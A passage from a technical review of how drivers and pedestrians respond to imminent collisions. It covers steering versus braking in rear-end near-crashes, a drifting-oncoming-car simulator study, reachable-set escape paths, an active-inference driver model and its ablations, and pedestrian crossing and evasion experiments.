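Findings from rear-end conflicts seem to contradict the junction experiments. *Steering or braking avoidance response in SHRP2 rear-end crashes and near-crashes* (Sarkar, Hickman and colleagues, 2021) examined 278 near-crashes and 8 crashes. The driver only braked in 255 of these events and also steered into another lane in the other 31. Analysts judged from the video that in 180 events the driver had an escape path (a course that would still avoid the collision) in a neighbouring lane. So most drivers who could have changed lanes only braked.

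The researchers trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, to predict which manoeuvre each driver chose. A representative tree generally predicted that drivers who had been watching the road and had an escape path would steer if the TTC was above 4.1 s when they first reacted, and brake if it was below. Urgency therefore made these drivers brake, whereas at junctions it made drivers swerve.

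The results conflict mostly because the studies cover different ranges of TTC. A TTC of 4 s is urgent by the standard of the rear-end events but comfortable at a junction, where swerving became the main response below about 2 s. The junction studies also measure TTC when the other car starts to move, whereas Sarkar and colleagues measure it when the driver reacts, perhaps a second later. A driver who closes at 10 m/s on a steadily moving car, with 4 s left, can avoid it by braking gently, at 1.25 m/s², and has no reason to swerve. With even more time, changing lanes is just as easy and lets the driver keep their speed. Together, the results suggest that drivers change lanes when they notice the danger early, brake while braking can still work, and swerve when it no longer can. Only an experiment that covers the whole range of TTCs could confirm this.

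Sarkar and colleagues offer another explanation, that drivers who notice late have no time left to steer. Four seconds is enough time for the manoeuvre itself, but it may not be enough to check the next lane, which a driver who has just looked up from a phone has not done. Drivers were indeed more likely to brake if their last glance away had lasted more than 1.3 s.

The 4.1 s figure deserves little weight, since it comes from one tree among 500. The forest's reported accuracy of 96% is also less impressive than it sounds, because predicting "brake" every time would be right in 89% of the events. To balance the two classes, the researchers duplicated the 29 steering events until they had 232. The balanced set includes nearly all the braking events (249), so the researchers seem to have duplicated the steering events before splitting the data into training and test sets. If so, the test set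 included copies of events from the training data.

### An oncoming car drifts into the lane

Johnson and colleagues, at Waymo and the University of Leeds, set out to vary the available escape path while keeping the time to respond the same. In a simple fixed simulator, 64 British drivers drove at 40 mph on a two-lane suburban road. After about 13 minutes of ordinary traffic, an oncoming car began to drift across the centre line, 5.15 s before the two cars would meet. The oncoming car stayed at 40 mph on a fixed path whatever the participant did.

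Each participant faced this emergency only once. Repetition changes how drivers respond. In *Behaviour-related parameters in time-critical driving-situations*, a set of German simulator studies, learning shortened reaction times by 0.2 to 0.4 s. Weber's participants collided more often in their first emergency than in later ones.

The British drive on the left, so the participants had the edge of the road on their left and the centre line on their right. The three groups differed only in where the oncoming car was heading.

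| | Steep | Medium | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car's path | Across the lane to its far edge | Into the middle of the lane | Just over the centre line |
| Participants | 21 | 22 | 21 |
| Braked | About 60% | About 60% | About 20% |
| Steered right | All but one | About 85% | About 60%, mostly to straighten up |
| Steered left | About 20% | About 50% | About 80% |
| Time to first braking or steering | Longest | Between the two | Shortest |
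| Avoided the collision | 19 | 3 | 20 |

In the steep variant, most participants braked and then steered right, passing behind the other car on the centre side. Braking gave the other car time to get across, and several participants then needed to steer only slightly. Others steered without braking. The two who crashed also steered right, but too late. In the shallow variant, nearly everyone moved a little to the left and then straightened up. Three participants were already so far left that they hardly had to steer.

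Drivers in the medium group were about equally likely to brake, steer right or steer left first. Many steered left and then switched to the right. A few only braked, which cannot prevent a collision with a car that keeps coming down the same lane. The three who avoided the collision all steered right without braking, and two of them then ran partly off the road.

The first reaction, usually lifting off the accelerator, came at about the same time in all three groups. The first braking or steering came 3.5 to 4 s after the drift began, and the only statistically reliable difference was between the steep and shallow groups. These times are more than double Green's 1.5 s for a surprise, but the drift, like the gradual conflicts in the previous section, took a while to become a clear threat. Participants had 5.15 s in total, which left them 1.2 to 1.7 s when they first braked or steered.

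Johnson and colleagues attribute the failures in the medium variant to uncertainty about whether the oncoming car would continue or turn back into its own lane. The gap on the right existed only if the car continued. The reversals from left to right fit this explanation well, since these drivers seem to have expected the car to turn back and then seen that it wasn't going to.

But geometry may explain part of the result. A car in the middle of the lane forces a driver who is also in the middle to move over by a full car's width. If the lane is 3.5 m wide and the cars 1.8 m, the steep and shallow variants required moving less than half a metre, ignoring the cars' angle. The medium variant was therefore both the least certain and the one that required the biggest swerve, so the experiment can't fully separate the effects of uncertainty and swerve size.

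### Escape paths as opportunities for action

The idea that drivers look for a way out goes back to at least 1938, when the psychologist James Gibson and the engineer Laurence Crooks described a "field of safe travel", made up of all the paths a car could take unimpeded. They held that this field exists whether or not the driver is aware of it, as *Reversible Dynamics, Asymmetric Actions* (2026) recounts. Gibson later introduced the term "affordance" for what an environment offers a particular animal. In driving, a 2 m gap affords an escape to a small car with good tyres, but not to a lorry on ice.

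In Gibson's theory, people perceive affordances directly, without inference. Johnson and colleagues disagree, because a driver can't tell from the view at the start of the drift where the oncoming car will be two seconds later. They define an affordance as an opportunity for action that the driver can expect to turn out well, given the driver's beliefs about the future and how uncertain those beliefs are.

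Reachable sets make this computable. A reachable set contains every state, meaning position, speed and heading, that a vehicle could be in at a given future moment. As *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) explains, engineers compute such sets to check that a system stays safe, traditionally at the design stage because the calculation is heavy. It proceeds in small time steps:

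R(τ + Δτ) = { s + Δτ · f(s, u) : s ∈ R(τ), u ∈ U }.

R(0) contains only the vehicle's present state. U is the set of actions u the driver could take with the pedals and steering wheel, and f gives the rate at which state s changes under action u. Each step applies every possible action to every state reached so far.

Johnson and colleagues compute the set of states each car could reach over the next 4 s. At each time step, they expand the oncoming car's set first, then the participant's, and delete every state of the participant's car that overlaps a possible state of the oncoming car. The remaining states form the drivable area. If any drivable area remains after 4 s, the participant has an escape path that works whatever the oncoming car does within its assumed limits. The participant's car is assumed to be capable of up to 6 m/s² of lateral acceleration in either direction. The oncoming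 car can steer back towards its own lane at up to 4 m/s², but cannot turn further towards the participant's side of the road than it is already heading.

If the cars will meet in T seconds and start accelerating sideways immediately, the oncoming car can shift by roughly 2T² metres and the participant's car by roughly 3T² metres.

| Time until the cars meet | Oncoming car can shift | Participant can shift |
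|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 8 m | 12 m |
| 1 s | 2 m | 3 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.5 m | 0.75 m |

Two seconds before a potential collision, the participant can still reach many positions on the road, but so can the other car. If the participant waits until the other car's position is nearly certain, they can hardly move aside.

In the steep variant, the drivable area vanishes as the car crosses the line, then returns on the right once the car is too far across to get back. In the shallow variant, it returns on the left when the car straightens out. In Johnson and colleagues' example of the medium variant, it never returns. This means that no path was guaranteed to work, but three participants still got through. Across all participants, the drivable area returned 1 to 1.5 s earlier in the shallow variant than in the others, which roughly matches the faster responses in that variant.

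The match depends on the assumed limits, which represent what drivers believe. If the model lets the oncoming car turn further across, the escape path in the shallow variant opens much later. Johnson and colleagues did not measure what participants expected, so the sets are more a plausible interpretation of the behaviour than a test of it. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) goes further by simulating the driver's decisions.

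Reachable sets also become unrealistically large over long horizons. At 4 s, the formula above gives the oncoming car 32 m of sideways movement, far more than the width of the road. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) describes this spread as a general weakness of reachability, and it matters most for planners that guard against the worst case. A shorter horizon keeps the sets small, but the result then depends on the cutoff chosen. In *The Field of Safe Motion*, Johnson, Engström and Victor apply the method to a wider range of driving scenarios and limit the sets with assumptions about what other road users could foreseeably do.

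### Judging a swerve after the event

Several earlier researchers regarded steering in front of a crossing car as a mistake. Li and colleagues attributed it to drivers following an automatic rule of thumb instead of properly weighing their options. Johnson and colleagues object that this is hindsight bias, the tendency to judge a decision by an outcome the person could not have known. Hu and Li, Weber, and Li and colleagues all programmed the crossing car to keep going, so drivers could avoid a collision by passing behind it but not by passing in front. If it had stopped or turned back, the results would have been different. When Lechner and Malaterre recalculated the outcomes of their own experiment with other movements of the crossing car, the number of collisions changed considerably.

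The new experiment shows the same thing with a single type of emergency. Steering left, the direction the oncoming car was moving, saved nearly everyone in the shallow variant but failed in the medium one. However, if the oncoming car in the medium variant had turned back at the last moment, several of the participants who crashed would have been safe, and the three who escaped would probably have hit it.

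Suppose a driver correctly judges that seven out of ten such cars will turn back, and therefore steers left. The choice is sound but fails three times in ten. Someone who studies only crash files will see only the failures, and may conclude that drivers have a dangerous reflex. Weber mentions an analysis of more than 2,100 accident reports that reached such a conclusion. In every junction crash where the analysis classed the driver's swerve as a reflex, the swerve followed the crossing car. Those reports cannot show how often the same swerve prevented a crash. Malaterre's estimate that drivers could have avoided 35% of accidents with the right manoeuvre has a similar weakness if it assumes they knew what the other vehicle would do.

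None of this proves that drivers weigh the odds well. In a simulator study that Weber describes, only 9.5% of participants could say afterwards which way they had swerved, which suggests little deliberation. Weber had a reason for letting the crossing car continue, because in real junction crashes the driver at fault has often not seen the other vehicle and so doesn't brake. If most crossing cars behave like this, steering in front of them is a poor choice even without hindsight. But crash files again leave out the drivers who looked up and stopped in time. To settle this, researchers would need to know how often crossing cars stop in all conflicts, including those without contact.

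## Can one model reproduce the whole of a driver's response?

Most models of emergency driving cover only part of the response. Svärd and colleagues' model covers when a driver brakes and how the driver adjusts the braking, but not steering. Engström and colleagues' straight line gives only a response time, and Johnson and colleagues' reachable sets contain every path open to a driver but don't identify the one the driver takes. In a June 2026 paper in *Nature Communications*, Schumann and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology and Waymo, presented a single model that covers when a driver responds, which manoeuvre the driver chooses and how the driver carries it out.

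### Preferences written as probabilities

The model applies active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions that it expects to lead to preferred and unsurprising observations. The theory treats preferring an observation and expecting it as the same thing. A fish expects to feel water around it and acts to stay in water, and a driver expects to stay on the road without hitting anything. The model represents the driver's preferences as a probability distribution p(o), which assigns high probability to preferred observations o.

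A plan π is a sequence of accelerations and steering movements for the next 6 s, in 30 steps of 0.2 s. The model calculates each plan's expected free energy,

G(π) = −Σ [ E(ln p(o)) + H(o) − E(H(o | s)) ],

and looks for the plan with the lowest G. The sum runs over the 30 steps, and E is the average over the futures the driver considers possible. The state of the world is s, and H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is.

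E(ln p(o)) is the pragmatic value, which is high if the plan leads to what the driver prefers. The other two terms make up the epistemic value, the amount the driver can expect to learn. H(o) is high when the plan could lead to many different observations, and subtracting E(H(o | s)) removes the variety due to unreliable observation. Suppose an oncoming car is equally likely to keep drifting or turn back. A plan that lets the driver see clearly which it does has an epistemic value of ln 2, or 0.69, for that step. The value is zero if fog makes the two look the same.

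The distribution p(o) is a product of separate preferences, so its logarithm is a sum of penalties. These preferences are to keep the initial speed, use the pedals and steering wheel gently, stay in the lane, avoid a collision or at least soften it, and keep enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The published settings imply the following penalties.

| Departure from what the driver prefers | Penalty per 0.2 s step |
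|---|---|
| 10 m/s below the preferred speed | 200 |
| 25 m/s below the preferred speed | 1,250 |
| Braking at 3 m/s² | 450 |
| Braking at 8 m/s² | 3,200 |
| Turning the steering wheel at about 195° per second | 110 |
| Driving on a lane line or in an oncoming lane | 1,000 |
| Every step after a collision at 10 m/s | 10,000 |
| Leaving the road | 15,000 |

For a driver travelling at 10 m/s, the penalty for braking is small, since even a standstill adds only 200 per step. At 25 m/s, the penalty for a standstill is larger than the penalty for driving on a lane line, which makes swerving more attractive.

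### One cycle of the model

Each cycle begins with perception. For a vehicle straight ahead, the simulated driver sees only the vehicle's visual angle and looming, and has to infer its distance and speed from these. The same error in the angle causes a larger error in distance when the vehicle is farther away. The driver can't see looming below 0.00215 rad/s.

The model represents the driver's beliefs about the other vehicle with a particle filter of 75 samples, each a guess at that vehicle's position, speed and heading. To predict the vehicle's movement, the model moves every sample forward while varying its acceleration and steering at random, which produces 75 possible futures.

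Random futures alone would make the simulated driver far too cautious, because in some of them any approaching car crosses the centre line. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* shows this with an earlier version of the model and an oncoming car that keeps to its lane. The simulated drivers moved towards the edge of the road, braked, or did both. Schumann and colleagues therefore bias the filter towards futures in which the other vehicle obeys traffic norms. With this bias, 19 of 20 simulated drivers carried on normally.

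The norm-conditioned particle filter multiplies the physical likelihood of each possible next state by a norm weight. This weight is either the vehicle's degree of compliance with the norm in that state or the harmonic mean of its projected compliance one step later and 4 s later, whichever is smaller.

The earlier version set compliance at 1 for a car in its own lane and 0.02 for a car in the oncoming lane. A car that is still in its own lane but heading out of it gets a weight of 2 × 1 × 0.02 / 1.02, or about 0.04, so the filter treats this future as 25 times less likely than staying in lane, other things being equal. Once the car is in the oncoming lane, its compliance is 0.02 whether it stays there or is about to return, so both futures get the same weight and the simulated driver stops expecting the other driver to keep to the correct lane.

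Next, the model checks the current plan against the predicted futures. The surprise ε is the difference between the best possible pragmatic value and the pragmatic value of the current plan. It accumulates as

E_t = E_{t−1} + λ ε_t,

where E_t is the accumulated evidence and λ is 10^−5.95. Below a threshold of 1, the driver keeps the plan and adds one step to its end. At the threshold, the driver makes a new plan.

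Suppose all 75 futures contain a 10 m/s collision 3 s from now. Half of the 6 s plan lies after the impact, so each cycle adds a surprise of about 150,000. Starting from zero, the evidence reaches the threshold after about 1.2 s. If only half of the futures contain the collision, the evidence takes about 2 s to reach the threshold, so uncertainty about the other driver delays the response.

Here, an event is surprising if it is improbable under the driver's preferences, so even a driver who foresees a crash perfectly is surprised by it. Irrelevant events, such as a car stopping on a parallel road, add no evidence because they don't make the current plan worse.

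To find a new plan, the model draws 100 random plans, keeps the 10 with the lowest G, and draws another 100 that resemble them. After ten rounds, it uses the best plan from the last round. Schumann and colleagues deliberately limit the search to a small part of what a driver could do, to represent how little a person can think through in an emergency. Plans must also allow 0.2 s for the driver's foot to move between the pedals.

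### A braking event, step by step

In one published run, two cars travel at 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 s, and the one in front brakes hard.

| Time | Event | Delay added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 s | The lead car starts to brake | – |
| 1.4 s | The simulated driver perceives the braking | 0.6 s |
| 2.0 s | The evidence reaches the threshold and the driver plans an emergency stop | 0.6 s |
| 2.2 s | The driver's foot has changed pedals and the car starts to slow | 0.2 s |

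The 1.4 s response time results from three delays in the model rather than being set by a parameter. The perception delay depends on distance. Here, the lead car must be almost 1 m/s slower than the follower before the driver can see it looming, and at twice the distance the difference must be nearly four times as large. The second delay depends on how bad the current plan looks, and only the third, the pedal delay, is fixed.

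At 25 m/s with a gap of 1 s, the simulated driver perceives the lead car's braking after 0.2 s, makes a new plan 0.4 s later, and brakes slightly while steering around the car. Schumann and colleagues attribute the faster perception to a smaller distance. But a 1 s gap at this speed is 25 m, slightly more than the 22.5 m in the first run, so something else must explain the faster perception.

The first plan in this run would leave the car between two lanes for a long time. The driver replans twice more and still ends up slightly off the middle of a lane. The cause is probably the limited search, which Schumann and colleagues regard as realistic. Real drivers do correct their swerves, but the human data used here do not show why.

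### Rear-end conflicts

The full rear-end test combined four speeds from 10 to 25 m/s with seven time gaps. Schumann and colleagues ran each of the 28 combinations 32 times, for 896 runs. They compared the response times with a regression line from a meta-analysis of human experiments, and the braking with a line from Markkula and colleagues' crash and near-crash data.

The model follows both lines closely. Response times stay near 1 s for gaps of up to 1.5 s and rise with longer gaps, and the simulated driver brakes harder when the TTC is shorter at the start of braking. Collisions occurred only at the shortest gap, 0.5 s, for which there are no human data. These results are limited evidence for the model because the researchers had tuned it to the human results, but they do show that a single set of parameters can produce both patterns.

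The model's choice between braking and steering is less convincing. In *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior*, the simulated driver never relies on braking alone at 20 or 25 m/s (72 or 90 km/h). Schumann and colleagues present this as a prediction for future experiments, and cite Sarkar and colleagues, among others, for the general claim that drivers tend to swerve if they have an escape path. But most of the drivers in Sarkar and colleagues' data who could have changed lanes only braked. The comparison is not exact, because the simulated lead car always brakes hard to a standstill, but a driver who swerves in every such event at these speeds seems unlike most of the people in those recordings.

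### The oncoming car

For the second test, Schumann and colleagues recreated Johnson and colleagues' experiment with the drifting oncoming car, mirrored it for driving on the right, and ran each variant 64 times. The simulated driver crashed in 82.3% of the medium runs, compared with 19 of 22 people (86%), and in 6.3% of the shallow runs, compared with 1 of 21 people (5%). In the steep variant, the simulated driver reliably escaped on the centre side, as most people did.

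One medium run shows how the crashes happen. In the simulation, the oncoming car takes 3.3 s to reach the centre line, and until then the filter favours futures in which that car turns back. The driver first changes plan 1.8 s before impact, braking sharply and steering slightly towards the edge of the road, which would work if the other car returned to its lane. Three more plans follow in the next 1.4 s, but by then the cars are too close to avoid a collision.

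Johnson and colleagues' explanation was that uncertainty kept drivers from committing to an escape path. The model turns this verbal explanation into a mechanism that produces about the right number of crashes. It is less accurate on timing. Its median response times are close overall, but in the shallow variant, where people steered soonest, the simulated driver steered at least half a second later. Johnson and colleagues linked the early responses to an escape path that opened sooner. The model may not reproduce this effect because the simulated driver searches for a new plan only when enough surprise has built up, so an escape path cannot trigger one by itself.

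People also braked more in the steep variant, while the simulated driver relied on steering. Schumann and colleagues suggest that individual preferences may explain this difference. The penalties may also contribute, because the penalty is 110 per step for a fast turn of the steering wheel and 3,200 for full braking.

### A junction without retuning

The third test is the most informative, because the researchers kept the parameters from the first two. It uses a simulator study that Ziraldo and colleagues ran in Guelph, Canada, and published in 2020. Participants approached a junction on a green light while a car on their right turned into their lane against a red light. Canadian law allows such a turn only if the turning driver yields. The lane to the participants' left was free.

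In one variant, the other car waited at the stop line and pulled out when the participant was about 4 s away. In the second, the car never stopped and would cross the line when the participant was about 1.5 s from the junction. Each of the 52 participants faced three such events, but Schumann and colleagues used only each person's first, because people responded differently once they knew what might happen. This left 26 human responses per variant to compare with 96 simulated runs.

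Like the participants, the simulated driver avoided most collisions with the stopped car but often hit the one that was still moving. Responses were faster in the more urgent variant, and the simulated driver's median response times were generally within 0.2 s of the participants'. The steering times are slightly less certain because Ziraldo and colleagues did not report how far the car's wheels turn for a given turn of the steering wheel, so the researchers used the ratio from Johnson and colleagues' simulator.

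When the other car never stopped, the simulated driver crashed slightly less often than people did. About a tenth of the participants in that variant, two or three people, crashed without any noticeable reaction. They may have been distracted, and the model does not represent distraction.

Matching new data with old parameters is much better evidence for a model than tuning the parameters to fit that data. But the researchers had to give the model one new norm, that a driver turning on red yields. An earlier version of the model covered only the first two scenarios, and the researchers later changed several parameter values and the way norms enter the model. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge how much of the final design was settled before the junction test.

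### Removing one mechanism at a time

Schumann and colleagues reran the tests with seven simpler models to find out which parts matter. The table combines the model without looming and the model that lacks only the looming threshold, because their results were very similar.

| Mechanism removed | Rear-end | Oncoming car | Junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence accumulation | Much faster responses | Much faster responses, crashes in most shallow runs | Much faster responses, no crashes with the car that never stops |
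| Random variation in predictions | Slightly slower responses | Much faster responses, no crashes | Much faster responses, no crashes |
| Pedal delay | Braking 0.2 s sooner | Braking 0.2 s sooner | Braking 0.2 s sooner |
| Looming or its threshold | Faster braking at long gaps | Little change | Little change |
| Traffic norms | Slightly slower responses | Fewer medium crashes, more shallow ones | Faster responses, almost no crashes |
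| Epistemic value | Some change in response times | No significant change | No significant change |

Without accumulation, the simulated driver replans in every cycle and brakes as soon as the oncoming car looks threatening. In the medium and steep variants, braking this early leaves enough room for the other car to pass in front. In the shallow variant, the driver has already stopped by the time it is clear which side is free, so it can no longer steer to that side.

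Random variation speeds up the modelled driver's response in some conflicts and slows it in others. In the rear-end test, the driver responds faster because the variation makes it consider that the lead car might brake even harder. With an oncoming or turning car, the driver responds more slowly because the variation makes the escape paths less clear. Without the variation, the driver mostly steers towards the centre side, whatever the oncoming car's path, and never collides with that car. Schumann and colleagues point out that this is better only in hindsight, because the other car could have turned back.

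At the junction, removing any one of accumulation, random variation or norms from the model prevents nearly all the crashes, which makes the simulated driver better than people. The full model therefore needs all three to match the human crash rate. That rate cannot show how strong each one is in real drivers, because less uncertainty combined with firmer trust in norms might produce the same result. The reduced models also seem to keep the parameter values tuned for the full model, and some might do better if tuned separately.

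The limited search also handicaps the model. When the researchers let it search ten times as many plans, crashes in the medium variant fell from 82.3% to 51.6% of runs, so in many of those runs the simulated driver had missed an existing escape path. In the shallow variant, crashes fell from 6.3% to 3.1%, but that is a drop from four crashes to two and could be chance.

### Hand-set values and missing variation

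Schumann and colleagues list 26 main parameters and tuned 13 of them by hand, usually trying three or four values for each. Most of these parameters can change a good deal without making the fit much worse, so the hand-tuning is less of a problem than it might seem, but the fit is sensitive to the accumulation rate λ and the collision penalty. The researchers also had to compromise on λ, because in the last two tests a slightly higher value improves the response times but makes the outcomes less accurate, and a lower one does the reverse. If no value is best for both, the model may leave out something about how a driver's timing relates to the choice of manoeuvre.

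Other settings change with the scenario. The researchers wrote separate norms for each of the three conflicts, although they say a general version based on road maps is feasible. In the earlier version of the model, they also adjusted how hard the driver expects the car ahead to brake, so that the driver would be comfortable with the gap at the start of each run. Someone who follows closely may well assume that the car ahead won't brake hard. But the model doesn't explain why a driver accepts a particular gap, so the gap has to be supplied as an input.

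The simulated drivers' response times also vary less than people's in the last two tests, because every run uses the same parameters and the accumulation has no noise. The missing variation can matter even if the average is right. In the earlier example of a car at 50 km/h with a pedestrian standing 25 m ahead, contact becomes unavoidable after a delay of 0.93 s. A simulated driver who always takes 0.9 s never hits the pedestrian, but many drivers would in a population whose response times vary around an average of 0.9 s. Schumann and colleagues suggest adding noise to the accumulation and varying the preferences between drivers.

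The model represents perception realistically only for vehicles straight ahead. It has no comparable threshold for sideways movement, so the long delay before responding to the drifting car must come, in the model, from the norms and the accumulation. Real drivers may also be slow to see a gradual drift, in which case the model reproduces the delay partly through the wrong mechanism.

All three tests include one other vehicle, which follows a fixed path. The simulated driver also assumes that its actions won't influence the other driver. This assumption suits experiments with a programmed car, but not conflicts in which both drivers brake or swerve in response to each other.

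Four of the seven authors worked at Waymo, which partly funded the Delft research. Waymo calls the model ReD and uses it as a benchmark for its own vehicles. The research code is available under a non-commercial licence, so other researchers can check the results and run the model on new conflicts.

### Does active inference add anything?

The epistemic value, which represents information-seeking, made almost no difference in these tests. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that without it their model would be conceptually similar to belief-space model predictive control. This established engineering method predicts a range of possible futures, chooses the plan with the best expected outcome, and repeats the process as new observations arrive. In Waymo's announcement of the model, however, Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who created active inference, calls the work "exactly what active inference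 was built for" and mentions information-seeking as part of its purpose.

Their explanation is that a driver in these emergencies can do little to learn what the other driver intends. The size of the numbers supports this. With 75 equally likely samples, the most a driver can gain by telling them all apart is ln 75, or about 4.3 per step, which is roughly the penalty for braking at 0.3 m/s². The penalty for driving on a lane line is more than 200 times as large, and the penalty for a collision is over 2,000 times as large. With these settings, curiosity can make a driver slow down a little before a blind corner but can hardly affect an emergency manoeuvre.

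The researchers give several reasons for keeping the epistemic term. It substantially changed the driver's behaviour in other simulations, where the driver's view was limited. Engström and colleagues used it in an earlier model to explain how drivers approach places they cannot see into, and how they divide their attention between the road and another task. In real conflicts, drivers can honk or flash their headlights, which may reveal whether the other driver has noticed them. A model that keeps the term could cover such behaviour without a new theory.

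They also argue that engineers usually choose a reward function for its practical results, while expected free energy follows from a general theory of living things. But the theory does little to determine what the preferences are. Any reward function r(o) can become a preference distribution by setting p(o) proportional to e^r(o), provided e^r(o) has a finite total over all outcomes. The pragmatic value is then the expected reward plus a constant. The penalties for leaving the lane or crashing were tuned by hand, as they might be in an ordinary planner.

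Evidence accumulation is another problem for the claim that active inference itself explains the model's results. In principle, active inference can produce accumulation without a separate mechanism, but Schumann and colleagues found it hard to get realistic response times that way and added an explicit accumulator. They expect that Engström and colleagues' earlier model, which has no accumulator, would respond far too fast in an emergency. The components that mattered in the ablations (accumulation, uncertain predictions, norms, and limits on perception and movement) could all be added to an ordinary planner.

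The theory seems to have helped the researchers decide what to accumulate. Earlier models accumulated looming or unexpected movement and needed a separate rule to filter out irrelevant events. This model accumulates a measure of how bad the current plan has become, so it needs no such rule and works for both braking and steering. An engineer could have derived the same quantity without the theory, as an expected cost, but the earlier braking models did not use it.

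Drivers' behaviour at blind corners would not show whether they follow active inference either, because an ordinary planner can also slow down to get a better view if it calculates how a later observation would change its choice. Schumann and colleagues' model leaves out that calculation for simplicity and rewards information directly. The two approaches make different predictions only when gathering information takes time or effort and cannot change what the driver does next. A driver who follows active inference might still look in that case, but an ordinary planner would not.

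## What do pedestrians and cyclists do when a collision is imminent?

An automated vehicle has to predict whether a pedestrian or cyclist will enter the road and, if they are already in its path, what they will do when they see it. Researchers have staged thousands of crossings to study the decision to step out, and they model it fairly well. They know much less about evasive action, because they can't ethically stage near-collisions with a real car.

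### Will the pedestrian step out?

Traffic engineers have long treated crossing as gap acceptance. The pedestrian compares the time until the next car arrives with a critical gap, at which they are equally likely to cross or wait, and a logistic regression gives the probability that they accept any other gap. These models don't include when the pedestrian sets off. A pedestrian walking at 1.3 m/s needs 2.7 s to cross a 3.5 m lane, so one who accepts a 4 s gap but hesitates for 1.5 s is still in the lane when the car arrives.

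Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, used evidence accumulation to model the timing as well. The evidence A for crossing changes as

dA/dt = s(t) − αA(t) + n(t),

and the pedestrian sets off when A reaches a threshold. As in the braking models, n(t) is noise, and α makes old evidence fade. The input s(t) depends on how soon the car seems likely to arrive:

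s(t) = arctan(m(T(t) − T₀)).

The input favours crossing if T is above the critical value T₀ and waiting if it is below, and m sets how sharply it changes. T starts from the actual time to arrival τ and adjusts it for other cues:

T = τ + β_D(D/v′ − τ) + β_A(τ̇ + 1) + β_H H.

Here D is the car's distance and v′ is 50 km/h, the speed the model pedestrian expects of a car. The coefficient β_D sets how much the pedestrian judges by distance instead of time. The β_A term is zero when the car's speed is constant and τ falls by one second every second, and it is positive when the car brakes. H is 1 if the car signals that it is yielding and 0 otherwise.

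The researchers fitted the model to 20 people who wore a virtual-reality headset and pressed a button to cross. The fitted β_D was 0.75, so the model pedestrian treats a car 2.9 s away at 50 km/h like one 4.6 s away at 25 km/h. People therefore leave themselves less time in front of faster cars. The model also depends heavily on noise. Without it, the evidence for a car 4.6 s away at 50 km/h would level off below 0.57 and never reach the threshold of 0.84. Even someone who measured the car's motion perfectly could therefore predict only the probability that this pedestrian crosses.

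The model's average crossing time for each scenario was off by 0.37 s on average, or 0.22 s when the car kept its speed and 0.47 s when it yielded. Pekkanen and colleagues then tested the model on 40 other people, who walked across a projected street between two cars. They refitted one parameter, added the coefficient for a yielding signal, and kept everything else. The average error was 0.44 s for cars that yielded without a signal and 0.52 s for those that also flashed their headlights. A flash had the same effect on pedestrians as 0.94 s of extra time. These errors are small for traffic simulation, but a car at 50 km/h covers about 6 m in 0.44 s.

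Accumulation models are not clearly the best way to model crossing decisions. Bontje and colleagues describe a 2025 comparison in which an accumulation model, reused without refitting, matched the data in fewer conditions than a model that combined a perceptual threshold with a simple choice. *Deconstructing Pedestrian Crossing Decision-making in Interactions with Continuous Traffic* (2023) also separates choice from timing, using a visual cue of collision risk to predict which gap people take and another model to predict when they start.

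Pedestrians often slow down at the kerb even when the gap in front of a car is long enough, and then cross it quickly. Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining human interactions on the road*, reproduced this hesitation by making the simulated pedestrian's perception of the car noisy. A pedestrian who is unsure when the car will arrive has reason to slow down, because slowing unnecessarily only loses a few seconds, while crossing could get them hit if the car arrives sooner than it seemed. Adding noise to the pedestrian's decision instead did not produce the hesitation. An automated vehicle therefore can't assume that a pedestrian who slows down has decided to wait.

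Experiments with automated vehicles have mostly extended this line of work. In *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024), participants in virtual reality faced an automated car that braked moderately, braked hard or did not yield, while virtual pedestrians beside them crossed or waited. The participants started on the pavement and chose when to cross, so the results are about stepping into the road rather than escaping a collision.

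In the publications that Bontje and colleagues reviewed, models of pedestrians cover only whether and when they decide to cross. All the models of emergency collision avoidance describe drivers, and none of the publications models cyclists.

### Emergencies in virtual reality

In *Safety envelope of pedestrians upon motor vehicle conflicts*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated an imminent collision in virtual reality. At Tsinghua University, 22 men aged 18 to 30 wore headsets and walked over a virtual zebra crossing on a green light. When they reached the middle of the second lane, a car in the third lane ran the red light, starting at 80 km/h and braking at 0.7 g. Stopped vehicles hid the car in one scene, and the view was clear in the other. The participants had been told only that the study was about crossing streets, but most went through both scenes and so were less naive the second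 time.

In 16 of 40 recorded cases, the participant never noticed the car and walked on, and 15 of these cases ended in a collision. In 13 cases, the participant stopped or stepped back, and 11 of these ended without contact. Nine participants ran forward, and six of them escaped. The other two stepped diagonally when startled, and both were hit.

Participants started an evasive movement about 0.8 s after the car appeared. They spent most of that time noticing the car. After noticing it, those who escaped took an average of 0.17 s to start moving if they went backwards and 0.24 s if they ran, compared with 0.41 s for those who were hit. Participants who were closer to the car's lane were more likely to run, so a vehicle can use a pedestrian's position as some indication of which way they will go.

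The average speeds and accelerations that Nie and colleagues report give a rough estimate of how far ahead of their starting point pedestrians get after they begin to react.

| Time since the reaction began | Steps back | Keeps walking | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 s | 0.2 m | 0.25 m | 0.4 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 0.9 m |
| 1 s | −0.2 m | 1 m | 1.8 m |

After a quarter of a second, the three positions are within about 20 cm of each other, so a vehicle that tracks only position can barely distinguish them. After one second, they are spread over 2 m, more than the width of a car.

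*Kinetic and Kinematic Features of Pedestrian Avoidance Behavior in Motor Vehicle Conflicts* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up from the same laboratory, measured the movements in more detail in 34 trials with 19 people. Reversing from 1 m/s forwards to 1 m/s backwards took about 1 s. One participant raised his hands as if to stop the car and turned to face it while moving away, and was hit. In one case where a participant ran forward, leg-muscle activity peaked 0.18 to 0.33 s before the body's acceleration did. A vehicle cannot measure muscle activity, so it cannot use this earlier signal.

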